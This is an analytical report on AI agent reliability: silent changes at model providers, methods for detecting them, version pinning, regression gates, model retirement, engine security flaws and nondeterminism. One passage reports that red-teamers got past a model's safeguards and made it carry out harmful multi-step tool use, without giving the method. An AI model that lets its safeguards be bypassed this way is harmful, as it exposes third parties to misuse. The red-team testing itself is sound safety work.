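OpenAI's repairs have also changed results under fixed model names. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI fixed what it called a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images, and told customers they did not need to do anything. The similar repair in September came three days after the two affected models went on sale. Both changes improved the results, but OpenAI announced them only when it made them. They still count as changes without notice, because deployers could not test their agents beforehand.

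### Changes to the harness

In March and April 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product. Users preferred the old setting, and Anthropic restored it on 7 April.
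- On 26 March it began to remove old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant to do this once per session, but because of a bug the program did it on every later turn. Claude Code went on acting with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
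- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

A dated snapshot would not have helped a team that used Claude Code, since the weights never changed. It would have been enough for a team that called the API directly from its own harness. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the API was unaffected. But the changes did reach the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents. Those developers may have thought the harness was their own, although Anthropic was still writing part of it.

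The second change is the clearest example here of a failure specific to agents. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning halfway through a repair may undo its own work, whereas a chatbot may only give a slightly worse answer. Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

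Anthropic denied hiding anything and told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes and shipped the fixes. Except for the reasoning setting, however, the documentation came after the damage. A self-hosting company that used a third-party harness and accepted every update automatically would have been exposed to the same kind of mistake. A company can prevent this by pinning the harness version, whether or not it runs the model itself.

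### Detecting a change from one token

These incidents became public because enough users complained and a provider then explained what had happened. Smaller changes may never become public. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to look for them, using the log probabilities (logprobs) that some providers return along with the text. A change in the weights or the serving stack usually shifts these probabilities slightly even when the chosen word stays the same, so tracking them can detect changes that comparing the text would miss.

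The method compares replies from an earlier period with replies from a later one:

1. Send the model the single letter "x". Ask for one token of output and for the logprobs of the most likely candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this until there are *N* replies from each period. The logprobs vary a little between identical requests, so a single reply from each period would not be enough.
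3. List every token that appears in any of the replies, and call the number of tokens *n*. If a token is missing from one reply, give it the lowest logprob in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. For each token *i*, work out its average logprob in the earlier period, *aᵢ*, and in the later period, *bᵢ*.
5. Take the average size of the differences: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first week and −0.7, −1.4 and −3.6 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so *S* is 0.3. Whether 0.3 is a lot depends on how much this model's logprobs vary when nothing has changed.

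A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce an *S* at least as large as the observed one. The researcher pools all 2*N* replies, divides them at random into two groups of *N* and recalculates *S*, repeating this many times. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which week a reply came from, and the random groups will often produce an *S* as large as the observed one. The p-value is the share of random divisions that do so. If the observed *S* is 0.3 and only 1 in 1,000 divisions reaches it, chance is a poor explanation and the model or its serving stack has probably changed.

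The researchers first tested logprob tracking on five small open-weight models, which they altered in 58 ways each, for example by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, a test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compared longer answers scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with logprob tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers.

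### 189 endpoints

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one company) from ten companies. They used a stricter rule than the permutation test because they could not check which alarms were real. They calculated *S* from two neighbouring blocks of 24 replies and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

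They flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints. The table gives the combined observation time for each company's endpoints, so ten endpoints watched for six months each would count as five years.

| Company | Changes | Endpoints | Years observed | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
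| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The other three were on xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. One of the Azure changes involved GPT-4o, although none of OpenAI's own endpoints changed. Microsoft and OpenAI may have been serving identical weights through different software, but the method cannot confirm this.

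The researchers asked some of the companies about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

OpenAI's result is encouraging for deployers who rely on its snapshots, but it is based on only 6.9 years of combined observation. If each endpoint changed at random an average of 0.43 times a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in that time. The true rate could therefore be one change per endpoint every two or three years. The total of 37 is also uncertain. Two of the changes appeared on both a free and a paid version of the same model, so the total may include two events twice. Another change, on Chutes, seems to have been a superficial one in how the host turned the model's output into text.

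Logprob tracking also misses several kinds of change. It uses only the first token of the reply, so it would not detect a host making the model end long answers sooner. It is also poor at detecting brief or partial faults. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing problem, a single monitoring request would have had a 16% chance of reaching a wrong server, and one strange reply among 24 would barely have changed the average. The method doesn't cover images either, so it would have missed OpenAI's image repairs.

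The biggest limitation is that many companies do not return logprobs. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter did. Anthropic was not among the ten companies, and OpenAI does not offer logprobs for GPT-6 Astra. The absence of changes at OpenAI in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models its customers now use for agents.

### Prompts on which a model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs only the text of the reply. It looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two possible next tokens are tied or almost tied as the most probable. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of token, and at its lowest setting the server should always choose the most probable one. A small change to the model doesn't alter that choice on an ordinary prompt, where one token is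 far ahead, but on a border input even a tiny change can make the server choose one of the two tokens every time.

Exact ties between a model's possible answers are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen, because computers round numbers and results vary slightly from one request to the next. The researchers try short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They send five of these prompts 50 times each to learn the normal mix of answers. To check for a change, they send each prompt three more times and compare the new mix with the old one. If a prompt that used to produce two answers about equally often now always produces the same one, the model has probably changed.

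In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method, called B3IT, scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the old and new patterns each lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI, a third-party host, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Two other hosts may have made a similar swap with a version of DeepSeek-V3.

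Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 53 endpoints were mostly cheap and cheap hosts may change their software more often. Border inputs also respond to very small changes, many of which an agent's deployer would never notice.

B3IT would miss a fault that lasted only three days, and it can't identify which part of the system changed. It also failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Customers cannot set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, so nobody can run the test on it as designed.

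### Many backends, steady output

The study of backend codes by Ristea and Mavroudis seems to contradict the finding that OpenAI's endpoints did not change. Across 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names, they saw 37 to 223 different codes per name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies. They conclude that a dated snapshot does not give a consistent serving configuration.

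One snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, appears in both studies. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in it between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis collected 129 codes for it between March and May 2026. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the studies measured different things, but because the periods do not overlap, OpenAI could also have begun to change its systems more often in 2026.

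A new code means OpenAI labelled something about the backend differently. The change might be another group of machines or a new build of the software, and neither necessarily affects the model's answers. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the codes but did not test whether answers with different codes differed in quality.

Much of the variety also seems to come from requests going to many backends at once. The researchers sent requests in 116 rounds of 100 for each model name. The snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 codes, so some rounds must have included more than one. If OpenAI spreads requests over many slightly different backends in roughly the same proportions every day, the codes will vary constantly while the average logprobs stay the same. Logprob tracking treats that variation as noise and reports a change only when the average moves.

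The codes are partly related to model names. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot. Two other snapshots shared no codes with any other name in the study. But new codes appear too often for a deployer to rebuild and retest an agent each time, and the studies offer little evidence that ignoring them does harm. OpenAI has deprecated the field that contains the codes, and its newer Responses API omits it.

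Ristea and Mavroudis are right that a customer cannot prove which system is behind a model name. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to certify that a system is the same one as last year. A company with a support agent only needs the agent to keep handling tickets correctly, and hundreds of codes are compatible with that.

### How often, and in which part

Providers change aliases most often, and they do it on purpose. OpenAI pointed its chat-latest alias to a different model about once every six weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026. A deployer can avoid these changes at no cost by using a fixed model name.

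The incidents above include no confirmed case of a provider secretly replacing the weights behind a dated snapshot. The unexplained changes at xAI and Azure might be exceptions, but a software change would look the same from outside. The known changes behind fixed names came from the serving stack or the handling of images. Anthropic's three faults and OpenAI's two repairs make five such cases in little more than a year. That is a minimum, because it includes only changes that a company found and chose to explain.

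The harness and system prompt can change while the model's name stays the same. Besides the Claude Code changes, Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached people using Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. These changes affect people who use a provider's finished product, but a deployer that calls the API with its own prompt and harness largely avoids them.

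Third-party hosts have the highest measured rates of change. Outside OpenAI, xAI and Azure, the logprob study found 34 changes in 31.5 years of combined observation, or about one per endpoint per year. All of them affected open-weight models. The published weights stay the same, but a host can change how it runs them or, as Together AI did, send requests to another model.

Open weights make such changes easier to catch and to escape. A deployer can run the published weights on a rented machine, send the same prompts to that copy and to the host, and compare the answers, which no customer can do with Claude or GPT-6. If the host's version has changed, the deployer can move to another host or run the model itself. But until someone makes the comparison, a third-party host's customers have less evidence that the model is stable than the measurements provide for OpenAI's snapshots.

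This only partly supports the control view. As its advocates say, changes do reach customers who have pinned a version, and some do real damage. But a deployer who uses an alias, or lets a provider run the harness, can remove most of the avoidable risk by switching to a fixed model name and a fixed harness, which requires no hardware. Self-hosting removes the rest, mainly changes to the serving stack.

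### What would settle the rate for agents

Nobody has yet measured how often these changes make an agent fail. The monitoring studies examine a single token, but an agent may produce thousands of tokens and make dozens of tool calls to complete one task. A small shift in probabilities could have no effect on the result, or it could make the agent call the wrong tool early on.

A useful study would run the same regression suite every day, with the same harness and simulated tools, on an alias, a dated snapshot, a third-party host and a frozen self-hosted copy. The frozen copy would show how much scores vary when nothing has changed. The study would also run a change detector wherever the provider allows it, and count how many detected changes were followed by a lasting fall in the agent's success rate. The suite would need some tasks with long pauses and some with images, because short text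 tasks alone would have missed both the Claude Code bug and OpenAI's image bugs.

Measuring how a model change affects an agent's success rate would be expensive. Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks and a change reduces this to 87%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,800 runs before the change and 1,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A much simpler project, DailyBench, tested five models on standard questions four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

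Providers could supply much of the missing evidence more easily, since they already know when they change their systems. If they published a dated log of changes to the serving stack, deployers could compare it with the dates of their agents' failures. Ristea and Mavroudis propose stronger disclosure, in which secure hardware signs each reply with a record of the exact weights and software that produced it. The customer could then see every change without trusting the company's log, but someone would still have to test whether the change affected the agent.

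## Does freezing a model keep an agent reliable?

Freezing a model prevents failures caused by changes the deployer didn't choose, but it leaves the agent's existing faults in place. Over time it also adds new faults, because a deployer who refuses all changes also misses repairs and better models. Whether the agent ends up more reliable depends on how much the deployer freezes, for how long, and how good the model was to begin with.

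### What a deployer has to pin

FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning*, a security control, requires financial firms to keep a register listing the exact, unchangeable version of every model they use in production. If the provider's version changes, the firm must approve the model again. The rule is sensible, but the model is only one of the parts that determine how an agent behaves.

A fuller record is a manifest, a file that lists the exact version of every part. This one is for the ticket agent, which runs on the company's own machines.

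| Line | Example entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every weight file | Someone loads a fine-tuned or compressed copy that has the same name |
| Tokenizer | Hash of the tokenizer files | The same ticket reaches the model as different numbers |
| Chat template | Hash of the template file | The model confuses the customer's words with the company's instructions |
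| Numerical format | 16-bit weights | A switch to 8 bits saves memory and shifts the probabilities |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.28.0, with all launch settings | An upgrade changes the arithmetic or a default setting |
| Drivers and hardware | Processor type, driver version | A replacement machine gives slightly different results |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, 2,000-token limit | Answers vary more, or stop halfway through a query |
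| System prompt | Version number in the code archive | Someone edits the refund rule and nobody connects it to the complaints |
| Harness | Version number, list of exact library versions | A library update changes how the program shortens long conversations |
| Tools | Version of each function and outside service | A renamed parameter makes every call fail |

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, since the model works only on numbers. The chat template adds markers that separate the company's instructions, the customer's message and tool results. A wrong template rarely causes a crash, but it makes the agent perform worse, and its engineers may blame the model.

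It is hard to predict how much a missing line matters. In tests by Pape and colleagues, changing the engine lowered one small model's score on school mathematics by almost 17 points but hardly affected a larger model. The tools line matters even when the model is stable. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent it runs for developers, and changed the names and parameters of the tools for reading, writing and listing files. Developers who ran those tools on their own machines had to rewrite their code by 5 October, when the old version shut down. Antigravity was a preview product, so they had some warning that it might change.

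Some settings are no longer available to customers of hosted models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings that it removed from the 21 October 2026 version of its API, so a request that includes it now returns an error. A self-hoster can keep the temperature setting.

A manifest records what the deployer asked for, which may differ from what the software does. Some models come with their own program code, and vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, lets a deployer disable that code. The US government's National Vulnerability Database reports in *CVE-2026-27893* that two vLLM files ignored that setting from version 0.10.1 until version 0.18.0. A manifest from that period could have listed the code as disabled when vLLM could still run it. Even with a complete and accurate manifest, two runs may differ.

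### Testing an update before adopting it

Sooner or later a deployer will want to change something on the list. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a procedure for deciding when that is safe. It has three parts:

1. A production contract states in measurable terms what the agent must do. For the ticket agent, it might require that every database query is valid, that no refund above $100 goes out without a person's approval, and that at least 95% of billing tickets end correctly.
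2. A regression suite groups the test tasks by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and scores each group separately. If a new model handles easy questions better and refunds worse, a single average could hide the fall.
3. A compatibility gate compares each group's score with the contract. If any group falls short, the gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. The deployer may then rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model, and test again.

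The researchers tried this by hand with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed largely consistent across models, but output for tasks that required a strict data format did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. Either change would break a harness that expected the old format, so the trial supports scoring the groups separately.

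The study by Chishti and colleagues is much weaker evidence on silent changes. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next, and they suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the difference. They also used Anthropic's web interface, where the company controls the system prompt.

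The gate works differently depending on who runs the model. With an alias, the new model is already handling customers' tickets when the tests begin, so the gate can detect a failure but can't block the update. With a dated snapshot, the deployer can test the successor first, but must move by the retirement date even if the successor fails. A self-hoster that runs the tests can reject a failing update and keep the old model for as long as it likes, which is the clearest advantage of owning the weights.

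Deployers also need to keep their tests on systems they control. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its evaluation service on 30 November, and advised customers to move to another tool.

### How many test tasks a gate needs

Chishti and colleagues admit they chose their thresholds by intuition, without a statistical basis. This is a serious gap because most regression suites are far too small to detect the changes deployers worry about.

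Suppose the ticket agent completes 91% of its tasks and an update would reduce that to 87%. The deployer wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and catches the real fall 80% of the time. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two success rates, the number of independent tasks needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

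The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, which here is 0.0819 + 0.1131 = 0.195. The squared difference between the rates is 0.04² = 0.0016. Each version therefore needs about 960 tasks.

A suite of 200 old tickets would detect this drop only about a quarter of the time. The drop would have to be nearly ten points for the suite to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Running each ticket five times does not give 1,000 independent results, because a model that misreads a certain kind of ticket will tend to misread it on every run.

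Deployers can save effort by giving both versions the same tasks and counting only those on which the results differ. If only the old version succeeds on 6% of tasks and only the new version succeeds on 2%, about 390 shared tasks are enough to detect the difference. The saving depends on how often their results differ, which the deployer learns only by running both versions.

Fixed thresholds can also give misleading results on small test suites. If a contract requires a success rate above 95%, an agent with a true rate of 96% meets it but would fail a 100-task test 37% of the time by chance. Even if a gate allows no security violations, 25 clean results in a row are still compatible with a true violation rate of 11%. A gate built on a few dozen prompts will catch an agent that writes in the wrong programming language, but it will usually miss one that has become slightly more careless with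 refunds.

### Losing access to a model

A provider can retire a hosted model even if the model never changes. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each model in service, usually a year after release. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name, and requests for it then returned an error. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that users who value a particular model have to switch and researchers can't continue their studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point.

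OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image models, and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". It seems to have departed from this policy on 14 October 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which both look like generally available models, would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained that this was "without required notice". Some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

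Google's practice is more dangerous for agents because a retired model's name may keep working but send requests to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it announced in its changelog that requests for that model were now going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September, Google had written that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain in service until further notice. It deprecated two of them on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, and began redirecting their requests on 1 December. Google gave customers of Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, 14 days' notice that their requests would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

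None of this was secret, but it means that a fixed model name at Google can lead to a different model within two months of release. An error would be safer, because the ticket agent would stop and an engineer would find out. With a redirect, the agent goes on approving refunds using a model that nobody at the company has tested. The outcome may also depend on where a deployer buys the model. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, requests for a retired model on that platform typically return an error.

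### The order of 12 June 2026

A government can cut off access to a hosted model without observing the provider's notice period. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because enforcing a nationality rule on a service shared by so many customers was impractical, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned on 1 July.

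The order probably did little direct damage to deployers, because few companies can have moved an important agent to Fable 5 in three days and the order did not name Anthropic's older models. But an agent that depended on Fable 5 alone would have done no work for about 19 days, and choosing a fixed model name would not have helped. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

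An open-weight model on a company's own machines would have kept running, because nobody outside the company could switch it off. A government could still forbid the company to use it.

Defenders of hosted models can reply that open weights are dangerous because no one can withdraw a model that turns out to be faulty. The June order followed reports that people had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Wheatley (2026) reports in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute did so within hours, and after two more days could sometimes make the model use tools to carry out several harmful steps. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the White House had first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model and that its chief executive had declined. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that it didn't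 detail the security concern. But the company agreed that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent legal process (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

The reply is strong when the danger is misuse. If attackers can turn a model into a hacking tool, withdrawing it protects people who never chose to use it, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are open. The reply is weaker when the danger is a deployer's own agent making mistakes, because the deployer can already turn that agent off. A provider can still help by warning the deployer earlier, based on problems its many other customers have had. Without that warning, a self-hoster may not learn in time that it should turn the agent off.

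A fallback model helps with both problems. If the ticket agent has already passed its regression suite on a second model, the company can switch to it within the hour, whether a government or the company's own engineers stopped the first one.

### Security flaws in a frozen engine

The inference engine, unlike the weights, is a large program that processes untrusted text, and researchers keep finding flaws in it. A deployer who pins the engine to one version keeps any flaws later found in that version.

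A deployer who pinned vLLM at version 0.11.0 and left it there would have been running an engine with at least four known flaws by late October 2026. According to *PYSEC-2026-2018* in OSV, a public database of software flaws, anyone with access to that version's API can crash the server and may be able to run their own code on it. vLLM fixed this in 0.11.1. Version 0.11.0 can also run a model's own code when the deployer has disallowed it, which vLLM fixed in 0.18.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a third flaw, fixed in 0.22.0, that lets a malicious model take over the server if Python runs in a mode that skips certain checks. Ferris (2026) reports in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that attackers can also exhaust the server's memory through vLLM's support for Nemotron-VL, a model that reads images.

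The flaws are not equally dangerous to a company with a support agent. Two of them require the deployer to load a malicious model. A company that checks its weights against a hash and never changes them will not do that, so freezing the weights protects it from both. The memory flaw concerns a model that the company may not use. The first flaw is the most worrying because an attacker only needs to send a request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes another flaw of this kind, which let an attacker take over a server running a video model by sending it a link to a video. A default installation of vLLM does not require a password.

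Deployers who update only for known security reasons can go without a fix they need. Versions of the Ollama engine before 0.17.1 let a stranger read the server's memory, a flaw that probably affected more than 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). The memory could contain system prompts, passwords for other services and other users' conversations. Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, but the researchers who found the flaw did not publish it until 5 May, according to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026). For those ten weeks, such deployers had no published reason to update, while those who accepted every new version were safe from the flaw. Yet NewMaxx also advises Windows users to turn automatic updates off, because the updater had serious flaws that Ollama had not yet fixed.

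At least one such flaw has exposed agents' data. In November 2026 an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a third-party host of open-weight models, through a flaw in the SGLang engine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents and the account details of about 100 users, and could have watched requests passing through one server. Self-hosters can run the same engine and may have fewer people monitoring it.

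Patching does not always help either. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described a flaw that had no fix at the time in LMCache, a program that stores intermediate results for engines such as vLLM. Attackers could exploit it only if the deployer had made the server reachable over a network, so configuration mattered more than version.

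Patching is difficult because a security fix is rarely released on its own. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors. A deployer who moves to a new release for one repair takes on hundreds of other changes, any of which might alter the agent's behaviour, and so has to run the whole regression suite again. The deployer can instead apply only the repair to the old version, but that requires engineers who understand the engine, or paying someone else to do it. By 7 July, about two weeks after NVD received the report, Red Hat had issued security notices for the flaw that vLLM repaired in 0.22.0. The flaw affected Red Hat's own OpenShift AI, among other products.

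A sensible deployer will therefore freeze both the weights and the engine. It can keep the same weights for a year at little risk to security, but it needs to be able to test and install an engine patch within days.

### A model that falls behind

The agent's surroundings keep changing while the model stays the same. The company launches a product that is missing from the model's training data, a bank changes the format of its payment records, and customers start writing about a new kind of fraud. A frozen agent can then fail more often each month. The company can handle some of these changes by updating the prompt or the documents that the agent consults, but each edit breaks the freeze and needs its own test. Tse and colleagues pointed out that repairs to the model itself reach only the deployers who install them.

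tianpan.co's *The Ship-and-Pin Trap*, an engineer's blog post from April 2026, argues that a long freeze also makes the eventual move harder. Engineers tune prompts to one model's habits and write programs that expect its exact way of laying out an answer. Nobody notices how many of these dependencies have built up until the model changes. The post reports that after some teams moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, about 15% of their data-extraction calls failed, but it gives no source for the figure. The mechanism is plausible without it, and fits the formatting failures that Chishti and colleagues saw.

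The post treats this as a debt that comes due when the provider retires the model. A self-hoster has no such deadline, so it can delay the move longer and end up with a bigger change to make. The remedy in both cases is to test each successor soon after it appears, even with no plan to adopt it. The post recommends running 50 to 100 well-chosen prompts every day or week, which is enough to reveal a broken format. However, even 100 tasks would detect the fall from 91% to 87% only about 15% of the time.

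A self-hoster also usually starts with a weaker model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If closed models kept advancing at the same pace, a deployer that froze a leading open-weight model for a year would end the year 16 to 19 months behind in those capabilities.

A lag in months is a poor predictor of how often an agent will fail at a particular job. The cyber estimate covers some of the hardest work agents do, but sorting support tickets may be easy enough for both kinds of model. Red Hat admits that most teams found self-hosted models too unreliable for agents, which suggests that the gap has mattered in ordinary business too, but it offers this as a general judgement. A deployer can find out how much the gap matters for its own job only by running its regression suite on the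 best model it could host and the best it could rent.

### Frozen or updated: a worked case

Suppose a company handles 1,000 tickets a week. A frozen open-weight agent fails on 6% of them all year. A stronger hosted agent fails on 3% for 50 weeks, but changes at its provider push the rate to 10% for the other two. Over the year, the frozen agent fails 3,120 times and the hosted one fails 1,700 times, or on about 3.3% of tickets.

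On a simple count, the hosted agent does much better. It would have to spend about 22 weeks of the year in its bad state for the two to perform equally.

However, surprise failures may do more harm than ordinary ones. The company knows how its frozen agent goes wrong and has built checks for those mistakes. A new fault, such as writing addresses into the wrong field, may get past every check and damage 100 records before anyone notices. If each of the 200 failures in the two bad weeks does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary one, the hosted agent's total harm is equivalent to 1,500 + 200*k* ordinary failures. That equals the frozen agent's 3,120 when *k* is 8.1. If only the 140 extra failures are more harmful, *k* has to be about 11. Values that high seem unlikely for a support desk, where most errors end in an apology and a correction, but plausible for an agent that can move large sums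 or delete records.

The result depends heavily on the performance gap between the models. If the frozen agent failed on 3.5% of tickets instead of 6%, a surprise failure would need to be only 1.6 times as bad as an ordinary one for freezing to be the better choice. Freezing therefore makes sense for deployers whose work is easy enough for an open-weight model, but those who need the strongest model available would lose a lot of performance.

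Losing access to a hosted model can also reverse the result. If the hosted agent had relied on a model that went offline for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, and had no fallback, about 5% of the year's tickets would have gone unanswered. With its usual 3% of failures, the agent would have failed on about 8% of tickets, more than the frozen agent did. But an unanswered ticket is generally less harmful than a wrong refund, because a person can still deal with it, and a tested fallback would have prevented most of the unanswered tickets.

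Freezing a model and self-hosting it are separate decisions, but the case treats them as one, as both sides in the debate often do. A company could freeze a hosted snapshot for a year and have a stable model that fails on 3% of tickets. Its only exposure would be to faults in the provider's serving stack and to early withdrawal of the snapshot. It could also run an open-weight model itself and replace it every two months.

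A fair trial would separate the two decisions. A company with a busy support desk could assign incoming tickets at random, for a year, to four agents that share a harness and tools:

- an open-weight model that the company hosts and never changes, apart from security patches
- a self-hosted open-weight model that the company replaces whenever a better one passes its gate
- a hosted snapshot that it keeps until the provider retires it
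- a hosted model that it replaces whenever a better one passes the gate

Comparing the frozen and updated agents within each pair would show the effect of freezing. Comparing the pairs with each other would show the effect of the choice of host, including the difference in available models. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which agent had handled each ticket, and the company would record the cost of each failure, the hours offline and the engineers' time. If each agent handled 250 tickets a week, it would reach 960 in about a month, enough to detect a four-percentage-point difference in success rate. The case for freezing depends on rare, expensive surprises, which would take much longer to measure and probably require more than one company.

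## Can a failed agent run be reproduced?

A deployer that saved every input and output of a failed run can step through it again exactly, even if a provider hosts the model. Getting the model to produce the same failure again is much harder. It requires the same weights, the same hardware and an inference engine whose results don't depend on what else the server is doing, and that engine must already have been in use when the failure happened.

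### Why frozen weights can give different answers

The same prompt often gets different replies even at temperature zero, where a server should always pick the most probable token. This happens because computers round when they add decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example using 1e20 (1 followed by 20 zeros). In (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, the 0.1 is lost to rounding, so the result is 0. In 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20), the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The lab also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

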